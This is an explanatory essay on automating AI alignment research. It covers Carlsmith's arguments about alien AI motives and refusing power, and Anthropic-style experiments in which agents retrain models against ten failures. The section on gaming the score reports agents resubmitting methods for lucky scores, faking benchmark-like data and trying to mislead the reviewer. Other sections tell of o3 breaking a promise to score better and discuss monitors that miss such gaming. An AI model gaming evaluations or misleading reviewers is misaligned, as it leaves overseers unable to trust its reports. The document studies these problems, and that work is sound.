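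Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, finds the first step plausible but doesn't think catastrophe follows from it. That conclusion depends on an AI that takes control of the world and reshapes it to suit its long-term aims. Almost any flaw in such an AI, even a quite human one, could be disastrous. Developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and won't do certain things, such as resist shutdown.

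A refusal of this kind concerns the action itself, not its distant results. An agent with a strict rule against lying won't lie now, even if telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later. An AI with a similarly strict rule against seizing power wouldn't need to share humanity's vision of the future. Its reasons for refusing could be fairly strange, as long as it refused in the situations it actually met.

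Carlsmith compares this with image-recognition software. Slight changes to an image can fool the software but would never fool a person, so its method evidently isn't human, yet it can still be reliable enough to use. Whether an AI tries to take power depends on how much it wants power, but also on how satisfied it is with what it can get by permitted means, how averse it is to forbidden means, how much it fears failure, and how many opportunities people have left open.

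This reply is strongest for AI systems of moderate ability, which still have few ways to escape control. It is weaker against Soares's point that a capable AI will keep finding loopholes in its own restraints. If a company tells an AI to make as much money as possible without breaking the law, every legal limit gets in the way of that goal, and a cleverer AI will find more ways around those limits. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real difficulty and that strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power if their drives are alien.

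Models may also not be very alien. Carlsmith points out that pretraining gives them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, and later training can build on those. Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes, because for most of history nobody had the concept of a gene. Some researchers go further and think a pretrained model can play many human-like characters from its training text, and that later training makes it usually play one of them, a helpful assistant.

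If that is right, a model that imitates Alice may acquire her restraint together with her curiosity, because the two belong to the same kind of person. One reader of Karnofsky's summary similarly suggested that the model would probably learn a strong preference for fitting in and following norms. Soares treats restraint and curiosity as separate patterns that a model learns at different speeds. Most of the misbehaviour researchers have found so far has recognisable motives, such as finishing a task or protecting a value, which gives some support to the idea of human-like characters.

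But human text contains many bad characters as well as good ones, and understanding a value isn't the same as holding it. The late version of o3 had the concept of a promise and described its own act as deception, yet it broke the promise because it predicted that doing so would score better. Similarly, employees sometimes lie to meet their targets.

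## AI systems that do alignment research, and whether people can check them

When Karnofsky and Soares had their debate, AI alignment researchers were hypothetical. In 2026 Anthropic built some and published accounts of their work.

The first experiment concerned weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment measured how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers a method recovers. If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model scores 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine Claude agents recovered 97% of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues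 conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers and that automating this kind of research is already practical.

### Ten failures with a score

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents retrain small open models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour:

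| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when put under pressure |
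| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

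share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0, while one that closes 30% on all three scores 0.3. Methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified.

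Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the others' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers.

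Scores rose for all ten failures. Models using the top-ranked methods also beat the original models on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the methods chosen for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always helped in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

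Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

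Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw a zero would have tried something else. A fairer test would give people the same evaluator and the same 48 hours.

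In another comparison, agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. But the agents that chose for themselves still had human guidance, because they had read the same survey of human research.

### Where the methods came from

Most of the agents' methods would be familiar to a specialist. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses, another standard technique. In a small test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run.

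The agents did respond to evidence. On two failures, they dropped their initial technique when another worked better. They didn't need to explore widely, and the variety of their ideas fell slightly as their scores rose. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas averaged 36 and 41, respectively. In the Petri conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

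The short papers were meant to let people follow what the agents had tried. Each paper gave the method's purpose, data and training procedure, and the agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. A second monitor rejected any method whose code differed materially from its description. The papers are a better record than human researchers usually keep, but they were probably easy to follow largely because the agents had taken most of their techniques from people. The methods also became more complicated during a run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people could follow an unfamiliar method.

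### Attempts to game the score

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

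The true rate could be higher, since the 39 are only the cases the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking model might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs. People can miss gaming too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, about research runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the measure. The team found this only when it analysed the logs.

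### What a good measure makes possible

When a task has a reliable measure, people can use a method without understanding it. Chen's evaluator tested the retrained model, so an agent could have found its method by analogy, trial and error or some process nobody would recognise. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can give such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can check the score. People would still decide what to measure and interpret surprising results.

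When a task's product is a trained model, a score is enough to check the work only if it covers everything that matters and the agent can't tamper with it. An untrustworthy agent could reduce sycophancy as asked and also teach the model something harmful that no benchmark tests for.

A measure also becomes less informative once agents optimise for it. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, with the Petri alignment score as its target. Petri had been an independent test in the main experiment. After about 60 hours, the retrained version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

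Other parts of alignment research have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important tasks in these areas lack clear criteria for success, and that people judge such tasks poorly. As a result, a safety assessment could look convincing but contain a critical error that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers could then release a dangerous system, confident that it was safe.

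Adding reviewers may help little if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a given error. If five reviewers are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance may still be close to 1 in 5.

### Judging proposals before there are results

Choosing which project to pursue is one of these tasks, because researchers must choose before they have results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make this choice as experienced safety researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, mostly in answer to questions derived from 93 human questions. Researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the researchers were highly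 confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the 92 comparisons, where guessing would average 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77% by checking the labels against scores from researchers in a different discussion pair. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable scored higher, 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions, perhaps because models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question when both answer the same one.

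Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but they performed near chance here. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

A low score could mean that a model has poor judgment or only that its judgment differs from the researchers'. The labels record what people preferred, and nobody carried out the projects to see which was better. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%, barely better than chance. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models wrote little and couldn't search the web, so perhaps neither the people nor the models gave a considered opinion.

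Models look much stronger when they are judged by experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. A model that matches an expert's score using half as much computing for its experiments counts as having twice the expert's "taste". The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 relative to the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

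These findings are compatible, because a model in TasteVal can correct a bad idea after seeing an experiment fail, and a model in TASTE can't. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compares models' proposals with what human researchers published the following year. The proposals matched the broad directions but not the concrete approaches. This shows that models would choose different projects from people, but not that their projects would be worse.

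### Trusting the result or the reasoning

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone can check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or trust it because of its authors' reputation and the review it received. People usually do both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence, so an argument that looks ordinary is harder to judge when it comes from an unfamiliar mind.

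Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, as Chen's experiment did. In what he calls normal science, people ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but further experiments or mathematics can expose mistakes. Much alignment research is normal science. Conceptual research, such as identifying future threats or making the overall case that a system is safe, has no number to improve and can't be checked by experiment or mathematics by the time people need to judge it, so they can only think and argue. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside this category because it made predictions that people could test.

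Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds and thinks they could help with the third. Automated researchers could, for instance, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which forms of AI assistance help people find them. They could also withhold recent string theory results from a model's training, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Both tests require someone to know the right answer, so it is uncertain how well the lessons would apply to questions whose answers nobody knows.

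One reader objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual insight. A person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper overlooks something, but nobody can verify its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other sciences have the same problem, so companies have a strong incentive to solve it. The reader largely agreed, but was unsure which training methods would make AI good at this work. If they were very different from today's methods, the resulting systems might not resemble language models, and much of the current thinking about how to check them might not apply.

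Models have since supplied central ideas in mathematics and computer science, which weakens the case that insight in general requires a new kind of system. One may still be needed for insights that nobody can check.

A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that capabilities research may always be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating the latter. Developers can ultimately judge progress in capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas they have to judge alignment by fallible human opinion and may not recover from a failure. Carlsmith accepts most of this for conceptual work, but thinks experiments give people a firmer basis for judging the rest of alignment research.

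### Why Carlsmith wants human-like philosophy

Carlsmith has also argued that an AI can be safe even if its motives are somewhat alien. He makes a partial exception for philosophy in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, because much of philosophy is extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, and advanced AI will constantly meet unfamiliar cases.

Different minds may converge in science because the world constrains the answer, but in ethics there may be no answer that every rational being would reach. People who ask whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments extend their existing values in a particular way, and they may care about extending them that way even if it isn't the only correct one. Carlsmith therefore asks for philosophy that is "human-like" as well as good. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of it, but thinks it will be harder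 to make sure that the AI reasons that way when it acts.

His main example is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict that a person will say yes if it phrases a question one way and no if it phrases it another way. It can't ask the person which phrasing is fair, because the answer could also depend on how it phrases that question. Developers can't postpone this problem, since the AI systems that help with alignment research will be talking to people throughout.

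Carlsmith limits the claim. He argues that nobody has to solve ethics before building advanced AI, and that an AI whose idea of honesty differs slightly from the human one could still be honest in the cases that matter. He also argues that it doesn't require subtle philosophy to recognise the worst behaviour, such as killing people or escaping from the developer's control.

One reader objected that the Aztecs' worldview was human too, so "human-like" covers a great deal. Carlsmith acknowledges that people may disagree even after reflection, and leaves open whose philosophy an AI should follow. Another reader worried that AI might overtake people in most fields while remaining poor at philosophy, and that it could then be too late to stop.

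### Ways to check an unfamiliar method

*Formal proof* is the most secure check, because a proof is valid no matter how it was found. But it establishes only the statement that was proved. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recalls that in the 1980s and 1990s some aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what was specified, because the specifications left out how pilots would misunderstand the automation. Alignment researchers would face this problem from the start, since they have no agreed formal definition of deceiving or manipulating someone.

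*Replication* can expose luck and fraud even if no one understands the method. Rerunning the winning method with new random seeds would show how much of its score came from being the best of 150. But replication can't reveal a mistake that every repetition shares. For example, sources disagree on whether nerve cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals in about 1 millisecond or about 10. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suspects that the faster figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells. If so, repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. Replication also becomes slow and expensive when a failure appears only after an agent has worked for days.

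*Prediction on new cases* tests whether a finding holds beyond the data that produced it. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check, as evidence of how it will do on problems they can't. But the problems people can't check may differ in ways that affect the model's performance. A model that recognises a test can also behave well only during the test. And developers can't safely use trial and error for the most dangerous situations, where a model has to behave well the first time.

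Interpretability could reveal whether a model is honestly trying to do good research, which would help even when people can't judge the research itself. But an honest model can still be wrong, and interpretability tools can miss things. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but caught the other one. Checkers built from different models may therefore catch more, but in Chen's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and approved the code.
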